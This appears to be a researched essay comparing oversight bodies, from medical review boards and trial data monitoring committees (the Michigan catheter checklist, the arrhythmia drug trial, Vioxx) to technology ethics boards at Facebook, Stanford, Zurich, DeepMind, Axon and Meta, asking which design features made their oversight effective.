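Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein to deliver drugs. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood and kill the patient. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins, designed a programme to make sure staff took five familiar precautions: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Hospitals in Michigan began introducing it in March 2004, with federal funding.

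Pronovost and his colleagues published results from 103 intensive care units in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2006. The average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (A hundred patients who each have a catheter for ten days make 1,000 catheter-days.) The median rate had fallen from 2.7 to zero within three months. After allowing for differences between hospitals, they estimated a reduction of up to 66%. The study had no control group, and when English hospitals later tried a similar programme, infections were already falling in units that had not yet started it. The checklist may therefore explain only part of the drop, but it was cheap and seemed unlikely to hurt anyone.

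Pronovost had taken the project to the Johns Hopkins review board before starting, as Foubister reported for the Commonwealth Fund. The board ruled the project exempt from full review. In July 2007, after a complaint, OHRP (2007) decided that the board had been wrong.

OHRP reasoned carefully. It found that the board had used an exemption for studies of existing data, although the infection data did not exist when the board received the application. Johns Hopkins argued that the Michigan hospitals had been improving their care, which is not research. OHRP answered that an activity can be both, and cited the project's paperwork as evidence. Pronovost had set out hypotheses in his application and said that the project would involve human subjects, and the published article repeatedly called the programme a "study intervention". OHRP therefore concluded that a board should have reviewed the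 project, that each participating hospital should have promised in writing to obey the Common Rule, and that patients and staff should have given consent unless a board had waived it.

OHRP asked for a plan to correct these violations. Johns Hopkins itself told Pronovost to suspend the project until its board had approved it, and by November he had stopped all work with the data, according to a second letter from OHRP (2007). Doctors in Michigan could still take the five precautions as part of ordinary care, but their hospitals could not record the results for the programme. Johns Hopkins also halted plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. The surgeon Atul Gawande called the government's decision "bizarre and dangerous" in a *New York Times* article quoted in Relias Media's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down*. Pronovost's team began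 seeking approval from 70 Michigan boards, a critic wrote on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog.

OHRP's reading of the rule is hard to fault. The problem is the rule itself, which makes the need for review depend first on an activity's purpose and only later on its danger. A hospital could have introduced the same checklist without asking any board, as long as it did not set out to learn something that others could use. The project came under the regulations because it collected evidence, even though evidence is patients' best protection against a well-meant change that turns out to be harmful.

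OHRP closed the case in February 2008. The hospitals were now using a proven checklist only to care for patients, and the data they sent to Johns Hopkins did not identify anyone, so OHRP (2008) concluded that the university was no longer doing research on human subjects. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review by a single board member and for a waiver of consent. If OHRP had said this the previous July, the university might have settled the matter in weeks.

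The reversal did not change the rule. In July 2008 OHRP told Pronovost that he could help hospitals in other states adopt the programme without a board's approval (OHRP 2008). The test was whether a hospital was introducing the programme "for a research purpose", or altering it to answer a research question. OHRP maintained that this was consistent with its earlier decision. Its acting director, Ivor Pritchard, told The Hospitalist that a study like the original would still fall under the regulations, though OHRP might not act on a complaint about it.

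It is hard to say how many patients the suspension harmed. Michigan's doctors already knew the five precautions and could keep taking them, so infections there may not have risen. The delay probably mattered more in states waiting for the programme, and to researchers elsewhere who decided that measuring an improvement was not worth the legal risk.

The two failures had opposite effects, but in both cases the decision depended too much on how people had classified the work and too little on how likely it was to hurt someone. Coast approved a dangerous trial because somebody had described the device as already cleared by the FDA. The Michigan project got into trouble because its board had chosen the wrong exemption and its authors had called it a study.

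### What researchers know about the boards' effects

Individual scandals cannot show whether boards do more good than harm overall. In a 2011 systematic review, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 studies of American boards. The studies covered how boards are organised, how long they take and how much their decisions vary, but included very little about whether boards protect research participants. GAO cited this review and three later ones when it concluded in 2023 that nobody had a validated way to measure how well boards protect participants.

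The evidence of inconsistency is much stronger. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported sending three deliberately flawed research plans to boards at major universities. The 22 boards that took part differed widely in how they applied standards of ethics, scientific method and consent. Lee Green and colleagues found similar disagreement by accident when they tried to study the treatment of high blood pressure at 43 clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers only wanted to observe ordinary care, and all the clinics belonged to the same organisation, so local differences are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

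Green's team spent about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months getting these approvals. That was an extreme case, and the newer requirement that most multi-site studies use a single board should prevent many others like it. A 2019 RAND Corporation study found that a single full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce that risk. Some members may have settled these questions before the meeting. Even so, the pattern resembles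 Coast's review, in which the board corrected the wording of the consent form and overlooked the danger.

### Whether the boards are worth their cost

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, concluded in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the review board system does more harm than good and should be abolished. He argues that research seldom injures people, that lawsuits and professional discipline already deter careless researchers, and that boards make unpredictable decisions without being accountable for them. Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, makes a related case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), but he wants to keep the boards and reform them.

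Both critics stress that a board's mistakes are not equally visible. Everyone knows whom to blame if a volunteer dies in a trial the board approved, but patients who die while it delays a trial of a treatment that works will never know that a board was involved. If a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year once doctors adopted it, a three-month delay in proving that it works would lose about 250 lives, far more than almost any single trial could put at risk.

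That calculation is correct for a treatment that works, but most trials do not lead to one. If only one trial in 50 produced such a treatment, the expected loss from the same delay would be about five lives per trial. The calculation also assumes that every day spent on review postpones the result by a day, but researchers often use the time to hire staff or negotiate contracts. The total loss of life may still be large across thousands of trials, and the critics are right that boards have little reason to count it.

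Defenders reply that the main benefits are invisible too. A researcher who knows that a board will read the plan may drop a reckless idea before submitting it, and no study of the board's decisions would detect this. People may also be more willing to volunteer when somebody outside the research team has checked the study. Defenders can point to Tuskegee as an example of what researchers did without such checks. It supports having some form of independent review with real power, but it cannot show that today's boards do this well. A study like Tuskegee would break so many current rules that even a mediocre board should stop it, and the typical board spends most of its time on very different studies.

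There is better evidence of the boards' burdens than of their benefits, partly because days of delay are easier to count than injuries that did not happen. The lack of proof that boards work is therefore not a strong argument for abolishing them, but it is a serious criticism of a system that has been compulsory for much American research since 1974, because its regulators could have tested it. Government advisers first urged HHS in 1998 to work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. One method GAO suggested in 2023 was to give boards mock research plans and see whether they notice the ethical problems, which would turn the Coast sting into a routine test with a proper sample.

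HHS consulted its advisers and held a public meeting in October 2024, where experts discussed four ways of measuring effectiveness. HHS did not adopt any new ones. GAO still marked its recommendation as implemented, because it had asked HHS to examine the options and to use them only "as appropriate".

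## Data monitoring committees: outsiders who watch a trial in progress

A review board approves a trial before anyone knows how the drug will affect participants, and afterwards it often cannot tell from individual injury reports whether the drug is dangerous. If a 65-year-old in a trial of an arthritis drug has a heart attack, the drug may have caused it, or he might have had one anyway. To find out, somebody has to compare the number of heart attacks among people taking the drug with the number among those who are not. In many large trials, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug, and the review board generally does not see results separated by treatment either.

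A data monitoring committee does see them at intervals during the trial, and advises the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial).

### Who the members are and what they see

The current US guidance on these committees dates from March 2006. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) would replace it, but the FDA still listed the newer document as a draft in July 2026. The draft keeps the basic design and describes current practice in more detail. Neither version is binding, and FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent, though the agency strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious harm.

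The sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up, generally appoints and pays the members. Most are doctors who know the disease or researchers who know how to run trials, and at least one should be a statistician. Apart from that payment, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment. But it warns that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually had some dealings with sponsors in their field.

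A written charter sets out what the committee will examine, when it will meet, who may attend and what it can recommend. The sponsor may draft the charter, but every member should agree to it before the committee sees any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's staff and the trial's researchers can discuss recruitment, drop-outs and late data, none of which reveals how the treatments compare. They leave before the closed session, in which committee members and the statistician who prepared the analysis discuss the results for each treatment. Even if the groups are labelled only "A" and "B", the results can reveal which is which, so the staff and researchers still need to leave.

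The sponsor has its own reason to accept this secrecy. If its staff knew that the drug was doing badly, any later change to the trial, such as a new main outcome, would look like an attempt to rescue the drug. A sponsor that doesn't know the results can change its trial in response to news from other trials without raising that suspicion.

The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor decides. Most often the committee recommends no change, and its report can be a single sentence, so the sponsor learns almost nothing about the results. In 2024 a committee found at a planned analysis that one arm of a melanoma trial had met preset criteria for futility, and the drug company Merck ended that arm (James, 2024, *Merck Discontinues Coformulation Arm of Phase III Trial Evaluating Vibostolimab/Keytruda Combo*).

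A sponsor that wanted to ignore a safety warning from the committee would find it hard to keep the warning private. The sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the finding to the FDA, which also asks to be told of all safety recommendations. The sponsor or the researchers must also tell review boards about significant new information, and a review board, unlike the committee, can suspend its approval of the trial. After the trial ends, the FDA can ask for the committee's records.

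### Five looks at the data

Suppose a company is testing a heart drug against a placebo in two equal groups and plans to continue until 500 patients have died. The committee will look at the results after every 100 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, like a coin toss. The difference in deaths between the groups then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of deaths, which is 10 after 100 deaths. The actual difference divided by this standard deviation is called z. If researchers analyse a trial only once, they conventionally call the result significant when z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens about 5% of the time when a drug does nothing.

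After 100 deaths, a split of 60 to 40 is enough to reach that score. A company that could stop whenever it liked would stop there and announce that its drug cuts deaths by a third, but if the split were only 52 to 48, it would carry on and look again later. Each extra look makes a false result more likely. With five looks, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of producing a "significant" result at some point, and with ten looks about 19%. (The figure for five is lower than 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, because each look includes the deaths from the earlier ones.) A company that could keep enrolling patients and checking forever would be certain to get such a result eventually.

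In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a set of boundaries that keeps the overall chance at 5%. For five looks, they work out as follows:

| Deaths so far | z needed to stop | Probability of such a gap if the drug does nothing | Split that stops the trial | Split that would pass an ordinary 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 73 to 27 | 60 to 40 |
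| 200 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 123 to 77 | 114 to 86 |
| 300 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 173 to 127 | 167 to 133 |
| 400 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 223 to 177 | 220 to 180 |
| 500 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 273 to 227 | 272 to 228 |

In this trial, the committee recommends stopping if, at any look, one group has at least 46 more deaths than the other. That gap is modest among 500 deaths but very large among 100, where it would occur in about one in 200,000 trials of a useless drug. The four early looks use up so little of the permitted 5% that the last look is barely stricter than an ordinary test, requiring a gap of 46 deaths instead of 44.

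Under such a strict boundary, the trial would continue after a split of 70 to 30, and if the drug works, some patients on the placebo will die whom it could have saved. But a trial that stops after 100 deaths provides little evidence about side effects or how long the benefit lasts, and doctors may not trust it enough to change what they prescribe. Committees therefore treat the boundaries as strong guidance and also use their judgement.

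Committees usually demand less evidence of harm than of benefit before recommending that a trial stop. Few people would want a committee to wait for 46 extra deaths among patients taking a new drug before advising the sponsor to stop giving it. The FDA considers the lower standard appropriate, although it notes that repeated looks at the data can produce false alarms about harm as well as false hopes of benefit.

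### The heart drugs that increased deaths

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent some of these deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out whether the drugs prevented such deaths. The trial tested three of them: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

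The researchers first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked in everyone in the comparison, by the measure doctors used.

The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, because they did not expect the drugs to be dangerous. The monitoring committee had them add a boundary for harm before it reviewed any results. In April 1989 the results crossed that boundary. The committee recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, and the institute did so that month. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking one of the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo.

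Debra Echt and colleagues published the final counts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, had killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo.

This comes to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Among 20 such patients, an average of 1.7 would have died with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference that a doctor treating them could not have noticed. The patients had serious heart disease, so each death would have seemed unsurprising. The doctor could also see on a monitor that the extra beats had gone.

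*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that drugs of this class killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. Any such figure is rough, because it depends on who was taking the drugs and how far the trial's results apply to them. In an earlier trial of a similar drug, nine treated patients and one patient on placebo died, but the researchers did not publish the results at the time.

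The trial of moricizine continued because the results had not yet shown that the drug was harmful. The researchers stopped the trial in 1991, after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

### The committee that let the Vioxx trial continue

In 1999 Merck was running a trial called VIGOR to test whether its new painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused less damage to the stomach and gut than an older drug, naproxen. The trial enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck appointed the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt to chair the trial's five-member safety panel.

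That November the panel met to discuss "excess deaths and cardiovascular experiences", according to *Brian Deer on Vioxx*. By the start of the month, 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, according to a later NPR timeline. Chance alone would produce a gap this large among 120 events about once in 2,000 trials (z ≈ 3.5). The panel had some reason to discount this, because a committee that watches for many kinds of harm will sometimes see an alarming difference by luck, but the gap kept growing.

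At its last meeting, in December, the panel decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. According to *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's investigation at length, Merck wanted to wait, but Weinblatt insisted. Merck then proposed to count only the heart problems reported by a date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed.

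Merck counted stomach problems for that extra month but not heart attacks, so the published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that, with all 20 included, there were about five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen.

The panel told NPR that it could not determine whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. The second explanation was plausible because aspirin, a related drug, prevents heart attacks, but Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University objected that there was no good evidence that naproxen did. The FDA draft also gives the panel some support, since it says that when a drug seems to be achieving its main purpose, a committee may reasonably let a trial continue to measure a possible harm more precisely. VIGOR was due to finish within a few months anyway.

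But whichever explanation was right, patients on Vioxx were having more heart problems than patients on naproxen. If naproxen did protect the heart, that was another reason to prefer it. The uncertainty mattered much more for what scientists could conclude about Vioxx than for someone choosing between the two drugs. The panel also had options short of stopping the trial, such as recommending that Merck warn the patients and ask whether they still wanted to take part.

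### The chair's ties to Merck

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck shares when he became chair, according to the NPR investigation. Soon after he accepted the company's plan for counting heart problems, while some patients in the trial were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the panel, then found that he had given presentations for the company in the summer of 1999.

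Weinblatt replied that he had always used his independent medical judgement, and that the panel had finished its work before he joined the advisory board. He had also pressed Merck for an analysis that it wanted to postpone, which is some evidence of independence. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) criticised Merck, and Ted Mayer, a lawyer for the company, defended Weinblatt in a response to it. Mayer pointed out that Krumholz, Ross and colleagues had a conflict of interest too, because they had consulted for people suing Merck. He also noted that Merck had presented the missing heart attacks at a public FDA hearing in February 2001.

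The contract was probably a larger financial interest than the shares. When Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, its share price fell by about 27% in a day. A similar fall would have cost the couple about $20,000, while the contract was worth up to $60,000. The contract came after the December decision, so it could have influenced that decision only if Weinblatt had expected it. Nobody has shown that he did, but a rule against such contracts until the trial is over would have avoided the question.

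A Merck employee also attended all the panel's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Another of Merck's lawyers said that her presence did not stifle discussion. Even if he was right, someone at the company heard about the growing gap while the trial was running. The FDA's draft would keep her out of the closed sessions, but VIGOR predated both versions of the guidance.

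Merck later paid for an investigation of its own conduct over Vioxx. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reports that lawyers spent more than 53,000 hours on the investigation and cleared the company. A securities lawyer who was not involved in the litigation told the paper that this conclusion "cannot possibly be surprising" coming from Merck's own counsel.

### Why one committee acted and the other did not

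The arrhythmia committee had the easier decision. Its trial was designed to count deaths, which are about as measurable as any outcome can be. AI may well have no equivalent. VIGOR was designed to count stomach and gut problems, and its original plan included no analysis of heart problems, so the panel had no boundary for deciding how many were too many. By Mayer's account, its members were rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. He called this a fitting line-up for such a study, but it was much less suited to judging an unexpected danger to the heart.

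The trials also had different comparison groups. The arrhythmia trial used a placebo, which could not have been saving lives, so the drugs had to be causing the extra deaths. In VIGOR the comparison group took naproxen, so the panel could also explain the difference between the groups by supposing that naproxen protected patients.

Merck set a rule for counting heart problems in VIGOR before the trial ended, but by then the panel and the Merck employee in the room had seen the trend. The arrhythmia committee's boundary was a much stronger protection because the committee had it in place before anyone could know whom it would favour.

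Money may also explain part of the difference. The arrhythmia trial's sponsor was a government institute with no drug to sell, so its committee's success does not show that a committee can resist pressure from a company. A later Vioxx trial is better evidence. To test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon, Merck compared it with a placebo in 2,600 people with no history of cardiovascular disease, according to Karha and Topol. In 2004 the results showed that Vioxx increased heart problems. The safety panel immediately stopped the trial, NPR's *Q&A* (2006) reports, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Suspicion of Vioxx had been growing for four years by then, which must have made the decision easier, but this time the comparison was with a placebo, so the result could not be attributed to naproxen.

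## Review boards already tried in AI and technology

Technology companies and universities have set up their own boards to judge research and products that the federal rules on medical review boards do not cover. Most of these boards depend on the organisation they review for their powers, funding and existence.

### An experiment that no outside board examined

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, then counted the emotional words in each group's own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The average effect was tiny, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, and the effect may have been stronger on people who were already depressed.

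Facebook published the study in June 2014 with two researchers who had worked on it at Cornell University, and many people were outraged. American law did not require Facebook, a private company, to have a review board approve the study. But Cornell had a board, and the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, required a review board's approval.

Cornell's board decided that it had nothing to review in the Facebook study, because Jeffrey Hancock, the Cornell professor involved, had seen only the results and so had not directly engaged in research on human subjects. Susan Fiske, who edited the article for the journal, mistook this decision for an approval. She understood from the article's authors that the board had approved the study, and chose not to second-guess it. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014) compares these statements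 with the article itself, which credits Hancock with helping to design the research.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma accepted on the journal's behalf that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent. The researchers had counted users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as consent, whereas researchers in a drug trial have to tell volunteers about that particular trial.

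Facebook outlined an internal review process that October. According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), employees must propose every study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing the colour of a button. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal subjects go to five reviewers, and work can begin only if all five agree that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the possible harms.

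This gives every reviewer a veto, whereas an American medical board can approve a study by a bare majority. But the five are Facebook employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, and they may count benefits to Facebook in a study's favour. They also rely on the research leads to send them the studies that need review. A lead might have approved the 2012 experiment without sending it to them, because it was partly an ordinary test of whether emotional posts keep users engaged. Jackman did not say how many studies the reviewers had vetoed.

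### No review, no grant

If Cornell's board had reviewed the Facebook study, it would have weighed the risks to the users but not the wider effects of learning how to influence people's moods, because boards are not supposed to consider such effects under the Common Rule. Much AI research has no human subjects. A group at Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to address harms to society, and made completing the review a condition of receiving grant money.

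*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which awards research grants. Applicants attached a short statement of their project's main risks to society and how they would reduce them. The institute judged the proposals on merit and sent those it wanted to fund to a panel of professors from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. The panel could raise further risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes. The institute released the money only after applicants completed this process.

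Bernstein and colleagues point out that an AI system built to help students stay in education might learn to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to leave. The researchers building it could bring in someone who studies disadvantaged students and test whether the system works across different groups. They can make such changes easily before the project starts, but perhaps not after they have collected the data and trained the model.

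The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the applicants at least once on all the large proposals and on 29% of the smaller ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in planning the research, possible misuse of the results and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

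These answers are encouraging but don't show that the process reduced any harm. The researchers were judging their own projects, and some would want another grant from the same institute. Bernstein and colleagues were also evaluating a process they had created, although they asked people from outside the process to conduct the interviews. The study had no comparison group of similar projects without a review.

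The panel could recommend refusing a grant, but the institute made the final decision, so the panel had less formal power than a medical board. Applicants still could not ignore the panel, because they had to finish the review before receiving any money.

*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on five years of running the review as a requirement for the institute's grants. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also advised researchers who asked for help but did not need a grant, and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society still lists a programme director for the review. Stanford University (2023) wrote that several major technology companies were using the review as a model, though a company can copy the statement of risks without giving anyone the power to withhold money.

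Researchers who don't need one of these grants can avoid the review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar review to another scarce resource, such as permission to hire staff. At an AI developer, computing power would be an obvious choice.

### The advice that Zurich's researchers did not follow

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed an AI study early but controlled nothing that the researchers needed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not disclose the use of AI, which broke the forum's rules. Some of their accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used another AI model to guess a user's personal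 details, such as age, sex and political views, from earlier posts, so that the argument could appeal to that person.

A committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the plan in April 2024. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging, and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling the participants and broke the rules. The university later said the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force. Swiss law requires an official ethics committee to approve research on diseases and the human body, but that requirement did not cover this study of persuasion.

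The forum's moderators also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. If a medical board had approved a study under the Common Rule, researchers would have needed the board's approval for such a change too.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers argued that the study was valuable because malicious groups could already be using AI in the same way, and said that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. Possible malicious use is a serious reason to study AI persuasion, but the committee had already considered the study, and its conditions would have allowed the researchers to do it in a different way.

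The committee had identified the main problems a year before the public did, so adding expert members would have helped little. The university said the committee would review such studies more strictly, but a stricter review will make little difference if researchers are still allowed to disregard it.

### DeepMind's reviewers and the move to Google

Some companies have invited outsiders to review their products as well as their research. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health division in 2016. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage. Streams did not yet use AI, but it used National Health Service (NHS) patient records, and many people worried about what Google might do with them.

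DeepMind gave the nine people it asked to scrutinise its health division unusually generous terms. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that its members had broad access, signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense. The company's only condition was that they publish a report every year. The members were unpaid and had a budget of £50,000, which they exceeded by about £9,000 in their first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

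In their first year, the reviewers used their freedom to commission a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of data. In June 2018 they urged the company to explain how it planned to make money from the NHS, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reports. They did not believe DeepMind had a hidden agenda, but they warned that the public would suspect one. They also wrote 12 principles for companies that work with health data, and DeepMind agreed to let the reviewers judge it against them every year.

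In November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the team behind the Streams app would join Google. DeepMind also halted the independent panel, saying it had been a way of governing a British entity and was unlikely to suit what was now a global effort, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*.

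This was a reason to redesign the panel, and Google discussed restructuring it before closing it. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* adds that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Nobody has shown that Google closed the panel to escape criticism, but the reviewers lost their role just as Google took closer control of the app, which many of the critics had feared. They could not delay the move, and their terms did not require a new owner to keep the panel.

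Huppert, the panel's former chair, later argued in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* for stronger legislation. He asked how anyone who trusts a company's current leaders can be sure that its future leaders will be as benevolent.

### The vote against the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts on policing, privacy and technology. The company appointed the first members and paid each of them $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. The board usually held two formal meetings a year. It could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice, as in 2019, when the company agreed not to put facial recognition in its body cameras.

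In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers, according to the members' statement quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced a much bigger project to place Taser drones in schools and other possible targets and surround these places with cameras that streamed live video, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the project without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

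Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that they could not accept the company's rush to announce this project. Only eight had voted against the small trial, so at least one supporter of it probably left too. The members evidently objected to how Axon had made the decision as well as to the drones.

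Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Smith argued that the drones could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea. He halted the project anyway. The resignations achieved more than the vote had, but a member can resign only once. The following year, after the nine people who had objected most strongly had left the board, The Markup reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

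### Meta's board and its trust

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designed its Oversight Board to be harder to ignore or close. Since 2020 the board has ruled on whether Meta should have removed particular posts or left them up. Meta has promised to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law.

Meta pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take its money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members, so they are not Meta employees. Members may serve up to three three-year terms. Meta helped choose the first members and still appoints the trustees, but a committee of the board proposes new members.

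Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the board used its binding power to make Meta remove two videos made or altered with AI, and called Meta's rules for AI-generated content fundamentally inadequate. One video imitated a Scottish politician's face and voice to attribute an invented remark about refugees to him. The other ridiculed a Muslim activist who had spoken about menstrual health. Meta had left both online, partly because none of its trusted partners had reported the first.

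Meta had to follow the board's ruling on the videos, but it did not have to change the rules the board criticized. The board may recommend a new policy, and Meta has 60 days to respond, but Meta can refuse. The board also cannot make Meta change how its algorithms rank posts, hire more moderators or postpone a new product.

This limit matters most when Meta changes its whole approach. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. That November it asked for the board's opinion, but only about introducing the notes in other countries. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the board advised Meta to withhold the notes or use great caution in repressive states, in conflict zones and before major elections. The board did not tell Meta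 to halt the expansion, and Meta would have been free to ignore such advice.

Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations that the Oversight Board made between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. This figure counts a clearer explanation of a rule the same as a major change to it, so Meta could accept most of the recommendations while rejecting the most burdensome ones.

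The board's future is uncertain. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. In May, co-chair Carozza announced in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING* that Meta would add enough money to the trust to keep the board running through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, reported that the sum was $13 million. Meta had initially put $130 million into the trust.

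A trust protects the money a company has already given but cannot make the company give more. The board has nevertheless kept criticising its funder. In October 2026 it accused Meta of repeated failures in handling political content before elections in the United States and Brazil, as The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports.

### Which design choices kept a board alive

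Jonas Schuett, Ann-Katrin Reuel and Alexis Carlier have studied how an AI company should design an ethics board. They group the choices under five headings: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, its decision-making (including whether its decisions can be enforced) and its resources (including funding and information).

Good members were not enough to save the boards at DeepMind and Axon, whose reviewers were respected and criticised the companies in public. Freedom to publish was not enough either, since DeepMind's panel had more of it than most reviewers do. Bad appointments can destroy a board, though, as in 2019, when Google closed a new AI advisory council about a week after announcing it because of protests over two of its members.

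Enforceability fits the record better. Stanford's researchers could not receive their grants until they completed the review, and Meta had publicly promised to obey certain rulings. Bypassing either board would have meant changing a rule or openly breaking one. Axon also had a rule requiring it to consult its board, but the company could make its announcement first and face the consequences later.

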